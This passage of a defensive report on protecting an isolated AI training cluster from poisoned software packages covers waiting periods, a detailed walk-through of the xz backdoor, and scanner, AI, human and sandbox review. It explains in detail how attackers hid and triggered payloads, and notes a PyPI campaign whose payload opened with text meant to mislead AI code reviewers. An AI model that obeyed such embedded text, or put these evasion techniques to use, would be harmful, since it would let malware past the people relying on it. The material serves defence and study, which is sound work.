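| Ultralytics, four releases | December 2024 | Less than a day each | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
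| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 27 March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April 2026 | Same day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | About 1 hour 20 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A three-day wait would have stopped every attack from Ultralytics onwards. It would have partly protected against torchtriton, since only people who installed the nightly build in the last two of the five days would have received the payload. A 30-day wait would have narrowly failed against xz. Version 5.6.0 would have become acceptable on 25 March 2024, four days before a developer investigating slow logins disclosed the backdoor.

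GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a larger review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026, and a short wait could have stopped most of those too. In September 2025, for example, an attacker poisoned chalk, debug and other npm packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed the poisoned releases after about two hours.

These collections omit undiscovered payloads, which are the ones that a waiting period doesn't catch. Even some known payloads remained available for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on analysing malicious PyPI packages with language models, mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. The table therefore supports a claim about conspicuous attacks on popular packages, but is weak evidence about quiet ones.

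### Someone has to go first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If a release is poisoned, those who waited are safe because others installed it first and got hacked, and somebody noticed. Paterson proposes that the package index hold back every new release for some days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a Linux distribution, similarly keeps new packages in its "unstable" branch for 2 to 10 days before they move to "testing".

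How much this matters depends on whether victims or scanners find the payloads. McMahon was a victim, and if every user had waited a week, the crash that exposed LiteLLM 1.82.8 would probably have come a week later. But scanners examine a release as soon as it appears, and reports from trusted researchers were enough to trigger the Telnyx quarantine. Waiting therefore works best if scanning is good, and it would still help if everybody did it.

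An isolated laboratory that waits is even more of a free rider than others who wait, because it sees no suspicious network traffic that might alert them. It can help others by inspecting releases during the wait and reporting what it finds.

### Payloads that do nothing at first

Waiting helps only if the payload does something that people notice, or if someone reads the code. GitHub concedes that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems. That seems too pessimistic about build systems, because how visible the payload is matters more than how it got into the release. The first two Ultralytics releases and LiteLLM 1.107.0 all came through compromised pipelines, and a one-day wait would have stopped them.

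An attacker who knows that the target waits 14 days can write a payload that stays inactive for 15. This takes the attacker little effort, although scanners get more time to find the code. Tampered loss code like that tested by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov would be even harder to notice.

Waiting adds less on an isolated network because most of the attacks that a short wait stops are credential thefts, which the air gap already blocks. The wait still protects the staging machine. On the isolated side, it mainly helps against payloads that do damage without a connection, as the runaway processes of LiteLLM 1.82.8 could have done.

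### Late security fixes

The usual argument against waiting is that some new releases fix security flaws. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and anyone who has not yet installed it is exposed. Dependabot and Renovate therefore exempt security updates from the wait. With pip, a user can skip the wait for a single installation by setting it to zero days (`P0D`) and naming the exact version.

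An air gap makes this delay much less risky. If batchfeed has a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to it run commands, an outside attacker still cannot connect to the cluster. An isolated site can therefore wait longer than the three to seven days common elsewhere. Thirty days is a reasonable starting point for packages whose new features nobody urgently needs.

Some flaws can be exploited without an internet connection. A bug in a library that reads images or model files may let a crafted file run code, and the laboratory might bring in such a file as part of a public dataset. An insider could exploit an unpatched flaw, and a payload already on the cluster could use one to gain more permissions than the researcher has. The team should sort fixes by how an attacker would reach the flaw, and hurry only those for flaws that can be exploited inside the air gap.

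The exemption for security fixes also needs a safeguard, because an attacker who controls a release can describe it as an urgent fix. A team can require an advisory from an independent source that identifies the repaired version, admit only that version, and inspect it more closely because it skips the wait.

### Why infrequent transfers are not a waiting period

Even a laboratory that brings in packages once a month has a waiting period only if it leaves out the newest releases on transfer day. If its staging machine had collected the latest versions at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026, it would have downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 eight minutes after its release. The monthly schedule would then have made matters worse, because the next routine transfer, with a clean version, was four weeks away. With a 14-day cutoff, the 24 March transfer would instead have brought in the newest version released before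 10 March.

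## The xz backdoor: a poisoned release from a trusted maintainer

Even a 30-day wait would have let in version 5.6.0 of xz utils. The attacker did not need a stolen account to publish it, because they had worked on the project for more than two years under the name Jia Tan and had become one of its two maintainers.

### How a compression library got into the login service

Xz utils compresses files without losing data. Lasse Collin began the project in 2005 and ran it unpaid. Most of the compression and decompression is done by liblzma, a library that other programs can load. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, list archive tools and the package installers dpkg and rpm among the programs that use it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use xz utils.

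sshd, the part of OpenSSH that accepts remote logins, does not need liblzma, and the OpenSSH developers' own version does not load it. But Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modified sshd loads libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma, so a compression library ran with sshd's full control over the machine.

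Python's standard `lzma` module calls liblzma, for example when a researcher opens a dataset compressed with xz. A `pylock.toml` file lists only Python packages, so it omits liblzma, which comes with the operating system, with a container image, or inside a wheel that bundles its own copy. An intake team that checks only Python packages therefore misses code that runs in the same processes.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

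On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first small patch, or proposed change, to the xz mailing list. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan sent more patches, which look harmless even in hindsight.

In April 2022, an account called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby, that long-term mental health problems had limited the time for it, and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin give up one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin called Jia Tan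 practically a co-maintainer.

The complaining users were probably fake. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

Jia Tan then gained control step by step. By the end of December 2022 they could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release, 5.4.2. That month they became the contact for xz at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed data to open-source programs to find bugs. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to run its tests with one xz feature switched off, and the backdoor later used that feature. Lins and colleagues recount that an automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed maintainer. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service they controlled.

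Most of Jia Tan's work was real. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 of their patches across several projects. After the attack, Collin reviewed the changes to xz one at a time and accepted nearly all of them, according to the review notes on the website of Tukaani, the group behind xz. He wrote in his statement *xz backdoor* (2024) that removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping only eight commits.

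Separately from the backdoor, the attacker sabotaged a build file by adding a single full stop at the start of a line. This made a test program fail to compile, so the build check wrongly reported that the system lacked Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up permissions it doesn't need. Nobody knows how the attacker planned to use this.

Lins and colleagues consider whether projects should ask for proof of identity before they promote a contributor. Debian's package maintainers do something similar when they meet in person and check each other's documents. But an attacker can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and making names public could endanger people who write privacy software. Lins and colleagues also suggest paying maintainers. A maintainer with time and money has less reason to accept a stranger's offer of help, and would cost more to bribe.

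### Hiding the backdoor in test files

The attacker had to get compiled code into liblzma without publishing its source. A compiled file in the repository would have looked suspicious, so they disguised the code as test data.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several test files. A compression library needs such files, including damaged ones, to check how it handles bad input. According to a note in the folder from long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files were made by hand, byte by byte, so they had no source code. Two of the new files contained the attack. `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz` held a short script, and `good-large_compressed.lzma` held a longer one together with the compiled backdoor.

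The code that unpacked these files was in `build-to-host.m4`, a build script that Jia Tan put in the release archives but not in the repository. An extra build file was not suspicious in itself, because maintainers of C projects often assemble release archives by hand and add generated build files that the repository lacks. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on and found that only 10 came directly from the archive that a hosting site generates from the repository.

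The script also shared its name with a genuine file, `build-to-host.m4`, in Gnulib, a collection of shared code from the GNU project. Funk (2024) compared the two on a security mailing list. The attacker's copy had revision number 30, and the genuine one had 3. The higher number may have been meant to stop build tools from treating the genuine copy as newer and replacing the attacker's file with it.

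Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) goes through the code line by line. In outline, this happened when someone built liblzma from the release archive:

1. The altered build script searched the archive for a file containing a particular pattern of # signs, and found the "corrupt" test file.
2. It exchanged a few byte values, which repaired the damage, then decompressed the file and ran the contents as a script.
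3. That script decompressed the large test file, discarded 1,024 bytes, kept the next 2,048, and repeated this about 16 times. It decoded part of what it had kept with a simple substitution cipher and decompressed it once more to get the longer script.
4. The longer script checked whether the build was a suitable target. If it was, the script edited the build instructions so that the compiled backdoor became part of liblzma.

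The script added the backdoor only if the build was for Linux on x86-64 processors, the usual kind in servers, and used the GNU compiler and linker. The build also had to be producing a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Otherwise the script stopped and the library was clean. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack, suggests that the package condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

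The same condition could have misled an intake team that compiled xz by hand in a sandbox to test it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a collection of reviewed packages and predicts that sandbox tests would catch build-time tricks like this one. But only a test that imitated a real package build would have triggered the trick in xz.

### From a checksum function to remote commands

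When sshd starts, Linux looks up the address of each library function the program uses, stores the addresses in a table, and then makes the table read-only for security. Some libraries offer several versions of a function for different processors. A feature called ifunc lets a small piece of code, called a resolver, choose one at startup, before the table is locked.

In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed ifunc support to xz, to select a fast checksum function. The improvement was plausible, and Collin reworked the code himself. Two weeks later, Jia Tan had OSS-Fuzz switch ifunc off. In the poisoned releases, the ifunc resolver called the backdoor, which let it change the table while the table was still writable.

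The backdoor stayed inactive unless it was running in `/usr/sbin/sshd`, so it would not have harmed a Python process that loaded the poisoned library. It also stayed inactive if it found certain debugging settings or signs that someone had started sshd from a terminal. Otherwise, it waited until Linux looked up the function `RSA_public_decrypt`, then put the address of its own code in the function's entry in the lookup table.

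Despite its name, sshd uses that function to check signatures during a login. Valsorda, the maintainer who later surveyed open-source compromises, posted early findings from analysts who were taking the backdoor apart, and Patrakov (2024) copied them to the mailing list. They describe an attack in these steps:

1. The attacker connects to the server and presents a login certificate, which includes a public key. A public key of this type contains a very large number, and the attacker uses that number to carry an encrypted message.
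2. The backdoor decrypts the message with a built-in key. It then checks that the message has a valid signature from the attacker's private key, and that the signature was made for this particular server.
3. If so, it runs the command in the message. The attacker never has to log in.
4. If anything is wrong, it calls the real function and the login continues normally.

Only the attacker could use the backdoor, because it required messages signed with a private key that nobody else had. Each signature was tied to one server, so a recorded message could not be reused on another. Infected servers responded normally to everyone else, so defenders could not find them by scanning the internet.

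### Half a second too slow

Andres Freund, a Postgres database developer at Microsoft, was running Debian's unstable branch. He noticed that sshd was using more processor time than usual to reject the password guesses that internet-facing servers constantly receive. Refusing a login for a nonexistent user took 0.807 seconds with the new liblzma, up from 0.299. Freund traced the slowness to the backdoor's search through function names in memory.

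Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a program that finds mistakes in how other programs use memory. Developers of Red Hat's distributions began to see such errors on 4 March 2024, nine days after the release. On 8 March, Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix that *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls a misdirection. Jia Tan made the real fix a day later by replacing the two poisoned test files, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, could also load further scripts from new test files, so the attacker would not need another excuse to replace old ones.

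Freund first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the backdoor was in xz's own releases. Freund warned Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributions on 28 March and told the public the next day.

A change to systemd would have stopped sshd from loading the backdoor once distributions adopted it. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, and systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the attacker knew the change was coming and hurried, but Cox calls this pure speculation.

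### How far the poisoned releases spread

The news site Linux Compatible collected the distributions' security notices. Most of the affected systems were test versions or rolling releases, which receive new software continuously.

| Distribution | Affected branch | Does its sshd load liblzma? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian | Unstable from 26 February 2024, testing from 5 March | Yes |
| Fedora | Rawhide (the development branch) and the beta of version 40 | Yes |
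| Kali | Rolling release based on Debian | Yes |
| Arch | Rolling release | No |
| Gentoo | Rolling release | No |

The accounts behind the attack pushed for wider adoption. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Emails from more unfamiliar addresses supported the request, and Debian adopted the version two days later. On 28 March, the day of Freund's private warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian.

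Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) says the backdoor was discovered weeks before it would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. That timing is right for Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, which both came out in late April 2024. But Debian's next stable release was more than a year away, so somebody might have found the backdoor before then.

Debian returned to an older xz as version `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1`, so that computers would treat it as an update. It also stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines, which might have run the poisoned code. Copies of the poisoned code remained in some container images. Collin published clean versions on 29 May 2024 and still maintains the project. FreeBSD's *ChangeLog* records release 5.8.3 on 31 March 2026.

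### Who was behind it

Jia Tan's identity is not publicly known. The name is almost certainly false, and one person or several could have operated the accounts. The attacker's goal is also unknown, because there is no evidence that they ever used the backdoor.

Jia Tan could have been an honest maintainer whose computer had been hacked, but Freund thought that less likely. The attacker would have needed control of the account for weeks while Jia Tan discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

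Many people suspected a government. Lins and colleagues speculate that such a long and complex operation points to a sophisticated organisation with stable funding. But Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's work would cost less than $1 million, and the backdoor perhaps another million. Criminal groups could also afford that, so the attacker's patience and skill are not enough to show that a government was responsible.

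Some analysts looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's commits. Colomar (2024) published such an analysis and then corrected it. Some recent commits showed Collin's time zone, apparently because Jia Tan had reorganised Collin's commits with an option that copies the original author's date. Collin gives other ordinary explanations in his review notes, such as commits that one of them made in the other's name by agreement. In any case, anyone can set a computer's clock to a false time zone.

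### Applying the earlier checks to xz

A check for dependency confusion would have found nothing wrong with the poisoned releases, because they were genuine xz releases that Jia Tan published on the project's own GitHub page. Someone might have questioned Fedora's recent change of download address from Collin's website to GitHub, but the project had officially moved its releases there.

The archives also came from a rightful publisher. Jia Tan signed them, and Persson wrote on a Fedora mailing list after the disclosure that Fedora had kept Jia Tan's public key since May 2023 to check xz releases, so the signature on 5.6.0 was the expected one. A team with a stricter rule could have stopped when the signer changed from Collin to Jia Tan in March 2023. But Collin would truthfully have confirmed the new maintainer, and 11 months of harmless releases followed.

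The signatures were more useful afterwards, because they showed which releases were Jia Tan's and which were Collin's. Julia, a programming language for scientific computing, distributes its own copy of xz. Its default version was 5.4.6, which had no known backdoor but was signed by Jia Tan. As users discuss in *PSA*, a thread on Julia's forum, Julia's maintainers also offered 5.2.5, which contained no commits from Jia Tan, after checking it against Collin's key and adding a security patch.

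PyPI did not yet offer attestations, and xz does not come from PyPI, but a similar rule requiring release archives to come from a public build pipeline would have made the attack harder. Jia Tan could not have added a file by hand on a private computer, so the altered script would have had to appear in the repository or the pipeline's instructions. A maintainer can still change both, but others can see the changes. Comparing a rebuilt archive with the published one could also have exposed the extra file, which a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed.

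A two-week wait would not have been enough, and Debian's delay lasted only six days. People noticed symptoms within those two weeks, but they reported them to the project, where the attacker answered the reports and released a version with fewer symptoms. A waiting period works less well against a malicious maintainer because the maintainer can explain away the evidence.

An air gap would have protected the cluster better than these checks, because this payload did nothing until the attacker connected. Even an insider would have needed the attacker's private key to use the backdoor.

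For system libraries, an intake team can reduce the risk by using a distribution's stable release. Debian's stable release at the time still had xz 5.4.1, the last version that Collin built before Jia Tan took over. Debian adds security fixes to such older versions, so the team can get the fixes without taking in a project's newest code.

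## Inspecting the code before it is admitted

The checks so far cover a release's origin and age. An intake team can also examine what the code does by searching it for suspicious patterns, having an AI model or a person read it, or running it on a sealed test machine, which cannot reach any other computer.

| Method | What it examines | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | The text of the code and the package's description | Time spent on false alarms | Disguised code |
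| AI review | The meaning of the code | Fees, and time spent on false alarms | Code the model cannot read |
| Human review | Changed lines or selected files | Many hours of skilled work | Small additions that look normal |
| Test run | Files opened, programs started, connections attempted | A spare machine that resembles the cluster | Payloads that stay inactive during the test |

### Scanners that look for patterns

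GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, searches a package's code and description for patterns common in malware (Datadog Security Labs, *Malicious PyPI packages targeting highly specific MacOS machines*, 2024).

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) compared GuardDog with a classifier trained on known malicious and harmless packages. With false alarms on 1% of the harmless packages, GuardDog found 6.6% of the malicious ones and the classifier found 95%. The researchers then automatically disguised the malicious code without changing what it did, for example by encoding its text. GuardDog found 1% of the disguised packages and the classifier found 24%. Training the classifier on disguised examples raised its detection rate to 87%, but only against the same kinds of disguise.

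The classifier also scanned 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. It found 180 of the 216 malicious releases (83%) and raised 781 false alarms, so about four in five alarms were false.

PyPI's staff cannot review that many. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms. The staff had about 20 minutes a week for such reviews when Vu and colleagues interviewed them for *Bad Snakes* (2023). At a stricter setting, the classifier raised only 81 false alarms in the 37 days but found just 92 of the 216 malicious releases.

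A single organisation has far fewer releases to check. Montaruli and colleagues tried the classifier on 1,596 releases from the same 37 days, covering 584 packages that a large software company used. At a more sensitive setting, which had found 91% of the malicious releases on PyPI, it raised 46 false alarms. None of the company's packages was under attack at the time, so the trial measured how many false alarms staff would have to review, but not how well the classifier would protect the company.

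These detection rates probably overstate how well a scanner would protect an isolated network. According to PyPI, most malware arrives as new packages, often with misspelled names, whereas the LiteLLM payload was in a package that people already used. A few malicious lines are harder to find in a large, legitimate library than in a small package that contains little else.

Measuring how much a release has changed does not solve this. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested the idea on updates to tools that AI agents use. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones, including every update that added a feature.

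A scanner is itself outside software, and a poisoned one can be the way in, as Trivy was for LiteLLM.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can assess whether code fits the package's stated purpose, which a fixed pattern cannot do. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 103 files, 10 of them malicious, with various instructions and settings. The models seldom missed malware, but in about half of the combinations of model, instructions and settings, most of the flagged files were harmless.

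The strongest model, GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. It dates from April 2025, so current models should do at least as well on this test. But the harmless packages had at most 260 lines of code and half of the malicious ones had 36 or fewer, which made the test easier.

In a second test, the models had to identify the suspicious features of 385 malicious files. They missed 77% of the conditional triggers, which make a payload run only in certain circumstances. A model can miss the trigger and still flag the package, but a reviewer relying on the model's explanation would not know what to test for.

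Supplying a model with expert knowledge seems to reduce false alarms. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up similar malicious code in more than 8,000 security reports before it judges a package. On 4,027 packages it was 99% accurate and flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones. It also found 54 malicious packages on PyPI that nobody had reported.

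AI review works much less well on deliberately unreadable code. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an AI reviewer rejected 98.3% of malicious updates when the code was readable. After the researchers hid the code with PyArmor, a tool that makes Python code unreadable, the attack succeeded 85% of the time despite the review. A second reviewing tool blocked the hidden attacks, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates that used PyArmor. That may be acceptable at intake, since open-source projects have little reason to hide their Python code and a team can refuse any release that does.

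Attackers also try to mislead AI models that review code. k-reel describes a 2026 campaign on PyPI whose payload began with text written for this purpose. A model's approval alone should therefore never be enough to admit a package.

The defence company Helsing uses a small model to scan every package and a large model to check the suspicious ones, according to its *AI-assisted vetting of software packages*. A security engineer reviews a package only if both models consider it malicious. This saves the engineer time, but a payload gets through if either model misses it. If each model finds 90% of payloads and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 81%.

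### What human reviewers notice

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find a backdoor in a model's program code. When the input contains a trigger word, the backdoor adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, which pushes the answer in the attacker's direction. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of the file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

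Fourteen machine-learning practitioners received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models. They had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, and they didn't know that the study was about security. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version for one model, and ten preferred it for the other.

The researchers then told the participants there might be a backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One found it in one of the two models. Several others marked harmless code as suspicious.

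The study is too small to give a reliable detection rate. Participants had only 20 minutes to review four files, but their task was easier than intake in one way, because they didn't have to find the right files among thousands.

An intake team knows which version it admitted earlier, so it can read only the lines that have changed. An analyst at Austria's computer emergency response team similarly compared aiohappyeyeball, a malicious package, with the real package it imitated under almost the same name, and quickly found some odd lines (CERT.at, 2025). Those lines led to a file of unreadable data, and the analyst pursued two wrong explanations and asked for help before working out the trick. An intake team's decision is easier because it can reject a release without understanding it.

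Reading every change still takes a lot of time. If an update takes an hour to review, a team that admits 200 updates a month needs more than one full-time reviewer. Reviewers also tend to skip files that aren't code, such as the test files that hid the xz backdoor. Reviewers can more realistically read only the riskiest changes: new startup files, build instructions, and code that starts programs or opens connections.

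### Payloads that stay inactive during a test

A test run can expose a disguised payload, because the computer needs the payload's real instructions to run it. But the payload may not run during the test.

The security company Island found eight PyPI packages that depended on this, in a campaign that began in September 2026. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes the latest pair. One package, mailreader, was a working library for reading email, but it also held an encrypted payload in a file that looked like a list of settings. A second package, confext, came from a different PyPI account and contained the code that loaded this file.

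The payload could be decrypted only if the program had already loaded requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, because the key was the name of one of that package's components. Scanning either package alone covered only half of the attack. In a test that imported only mailreader, the package behaved like a harmless email reader, but a developer whose program imported requests first got the malware.

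Once active, the malware installed a `.pth` file that remained after the user uninstalled the package. It also fetched further code from the internet. An air gap would have blocked that download, but an attacker could use the same kind of lock on a payload that needs no connection.

Other payloads check the machine itself. In May 2026 attackers published three poisoned releases of Microsoft's durabletask package. The code that Aikido reproduces ran only on Linux and hid any errors, so a test on a Windows machine would have found nothing. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that the payload also skipped computers with Russian language settings.

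A payload meant for a training cluster could check for anything that distinguishes a cluster from an ordinary computer. The test machine therefore has to match it in several ways:

| What a payload could check | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Operating system, processor and language settings | The same as on the cluster |
| Other packages | Everything in the lock file, loaded by a real training program |
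| Accelerator chips and number of processes | Some of the same chips, and a job that starts several processes |
| Computer names, user names and job settings | Realistic copies of the cluster's own |
| Date and running time | A clock set ahead in some runs, and at least one long run |
| Internet access | One run without a connection and one with a simulated internet |

The last row matters because some payloads do nothing without a connection, while the November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud could delete files when it lost its connection. The simplest way to meet most of these conditions is to test on a spare machine of the same kind as those in the cluster and erase it after each test. The machine should hold fake passwords and fake model files so that staff can see whether a package touches them.

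Even a perfect copy would not reveal every attack. The tampered loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested opens no unusual files and attempts no connections. To catch it, the team can compute the loss with the old and new versions on the same small batch of data and compare the results. An attacker could evade this check by writing the code to leave the loss unchanged until training has run for some hours.

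### Lily: comparing how two versions behave

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that makes test runs more systematic. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. During each run, Lily records which types of system call the program makes, meaning requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

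Lily checks a new version in four steps:

1. It runs the new version on inputs saved from earlier tests. The combinations of system calls that occur count as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and picks out inputs that produce any other combination.
3. It runs the old version on those inputs. If the old version produces the same combination, the update did not cause it, and Lily ignores it. Otherwise Lily raises an alarm.
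4. It lists the changed lines that the suspicious input reached and that led to the unusual calls.

Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with vsFTPd, a file-transfer server that attackers poisoned in 2011. Anyone who logged in with a user name containing ":)" got full control of the machine. Fuzzing eventually produces such a name, and the server then makes a combination of calls it never normally makes. The poisoned release differed from the previous one in 1,407 lines, and Lily's report narrowed these down to seven.

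The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, each with one backdoor, of which three came from real attacks and ten were invented. They tested both single commits (individual changes to a project's code) and whole releases, and ran each test 20 times because fuzzing is partly random.

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored versions | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that found the backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
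| Harmless versions | 432 | 50 |
| Runs with a false alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily found every backdoor in at least one of its 20 runs. False alarms stay low because Lily flags behaviour only if it is both new and unusual for the new version. False alarms on releases rose to 58% when the researchers had Lily flag everything new, and to 20% when they had it flag everything unusual.

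Lily can only check code that the fuzzing reaches, which averaged about 32% of the changed lines. An attacker can also weaken detection by first adding the trigger without the harmful part, so that Lily saves inputs containing the trigger as normal. In a simulation of this attack, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms to 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

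Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented the attacks on the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD and on the programming language PHP. They do not claim this for xz, which is not in the existing collection of backdoors from which they took their test programs.

Lily would probably have missed the xz backdoor anyway. A fuzzer for xz runs the compression library on its own, but the backdoor stayed inactive outside the login service. Even there it needed a message signed with the attacker's private key, which fuzzing cannot produce by chance.

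Kokkonis and colleagues argue that code that fuzzing cannot reach may attract attention, because projects receive reports showing which lines the tests reached. They suggest this may be why the xz attackers interfered with fuzzing. But those reports describe source code, and the harmful part of xz was already compiled.

For an AI developer, a more serious gap is the assumption that every meaningful backdoor must make system calls. A backdoor that opens a login or deletes files does, but tampered loss code only changes numbers in memory, so Lily would have nothing to flag. All 13 test programs are also written in C or C++, so the results apply more directly to compiled libraries than to Python code.

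### Why almost every alarm is false

Lily's figures for releases look good, but poisoned releases are so rare that nearly all its alarms would be false. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is poisoned. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for the packages that a careful team admits. The share of alarms that are real is then:

(0.0001 × 0.83) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.83 + 0.9999 × 0.043) ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.2%

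A team that admits 200 updates a month would get about nine false alarms a month. It would receive a poisoned release about once every four years. It would get a real alarm about once every five years, after about 500 false ones. If one release in 1,000 were poisoned, about 2% of alarms would be real.

At half an hour each, nine alarms a month take less than five hours, which is manageable. But staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one too. A fixed rule helps prevent this. The release stays out until someone has explained the alarm in writing, and if nobody can, the team keeps the old version.

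The number of alarms could also be much lower. Lily's releases came from successive versions of Debian and Ubuntu, so some pairs were years apart and differed by more than a million lines. At the false-alarm rate for single commits, the team would get about one alarm every two or three months. The rate for monthly updates falls somewhere in between, which is a reason to update in small steps. A team may also learn which packages cause false alarms, since 40 of the 43 came from two releases of one sound library.

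If a release raises no alarm, its chance of being poisoned falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 56,000, only about a sixfold reduction.

### Compiled code leaves little to read

Many of the most important packages on a training cluster are wheels that contain a lot of machine code. A team cannot reject them for being unreadable, because that would exclude PyTorch.

AI models can analyse some machine code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added simple backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and had AI agents look for the backdoors using tools such as Ghidra, without the source code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models raised false alarms 28% of the time. At that rate, a team checking 200 clean updates a month would get about 56 false alarms.

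A model can find the evidence and still get the answer wrong. In one case, the researchers had altered dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it ran any command hidden in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and identified that it ran commands, but treated this as a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from.

A later ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, lists a model that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The test has only 33 tasks, so this does not establish a false-alarm rate near zero. The ranking also omits the models released in late 2026, which may do considerably better.

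AI review of compiled programs is already useful as an extra check. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes a trial at VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In one day, its AI system examined 9,981 Apple programs that were new to the service. It found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had flagged and helped identify 30 antivirus false alarms. The trial did not establish how much malware the system missed.

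A project's source code is much easier to review than its wheels, but reviewing it protects the cluster only if the wheel was built from that source. The team can ensure this by building the wheel itself.

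## Rebuilding packages from source and comparing the results

An intake team that builds batchfeed's wheel from source can install its own wheel instead of the one on PyPI. It can also compare the two. If they differ, someone may have tampered with the published wheel during the build or upload, as happened to Ultralytics and LiteLLM.

The comparison is simplest when the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source built in the same specified environment always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Few published Python wheels can be matched this exactly today, so most of the work is telling harmless differences from harmful ones.

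### How a difference exposes tampering

Suppose that three organisations build batchfeed 1.4.0 independently. If the build is reproducible, this holds for any two of them:

if source₁ = source₂, then build₁(source₁) = build₂(source₂)

The wheels from the three build machines therefore have the same hash. An attacker who controls one machine can add a payload to its wheel, but that wheel's hash will no longer match the other two. To stay hidden, the attacker has to tamper with all three builds in the same way, or put the payload in the source code, where reviewers can read it. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) proposes comparing the results of independent builders to establish trust in compiled software whose source is public.

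A match shows that the wheel came from the source, but the source can still be malicious. If a maintainer commits tampered loss code to the repository, every honest builder will produce the same poisoned wheel.

### Why honest builds differ

Two honest builds of the same source often give different files. These are common causes:

| Cause | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
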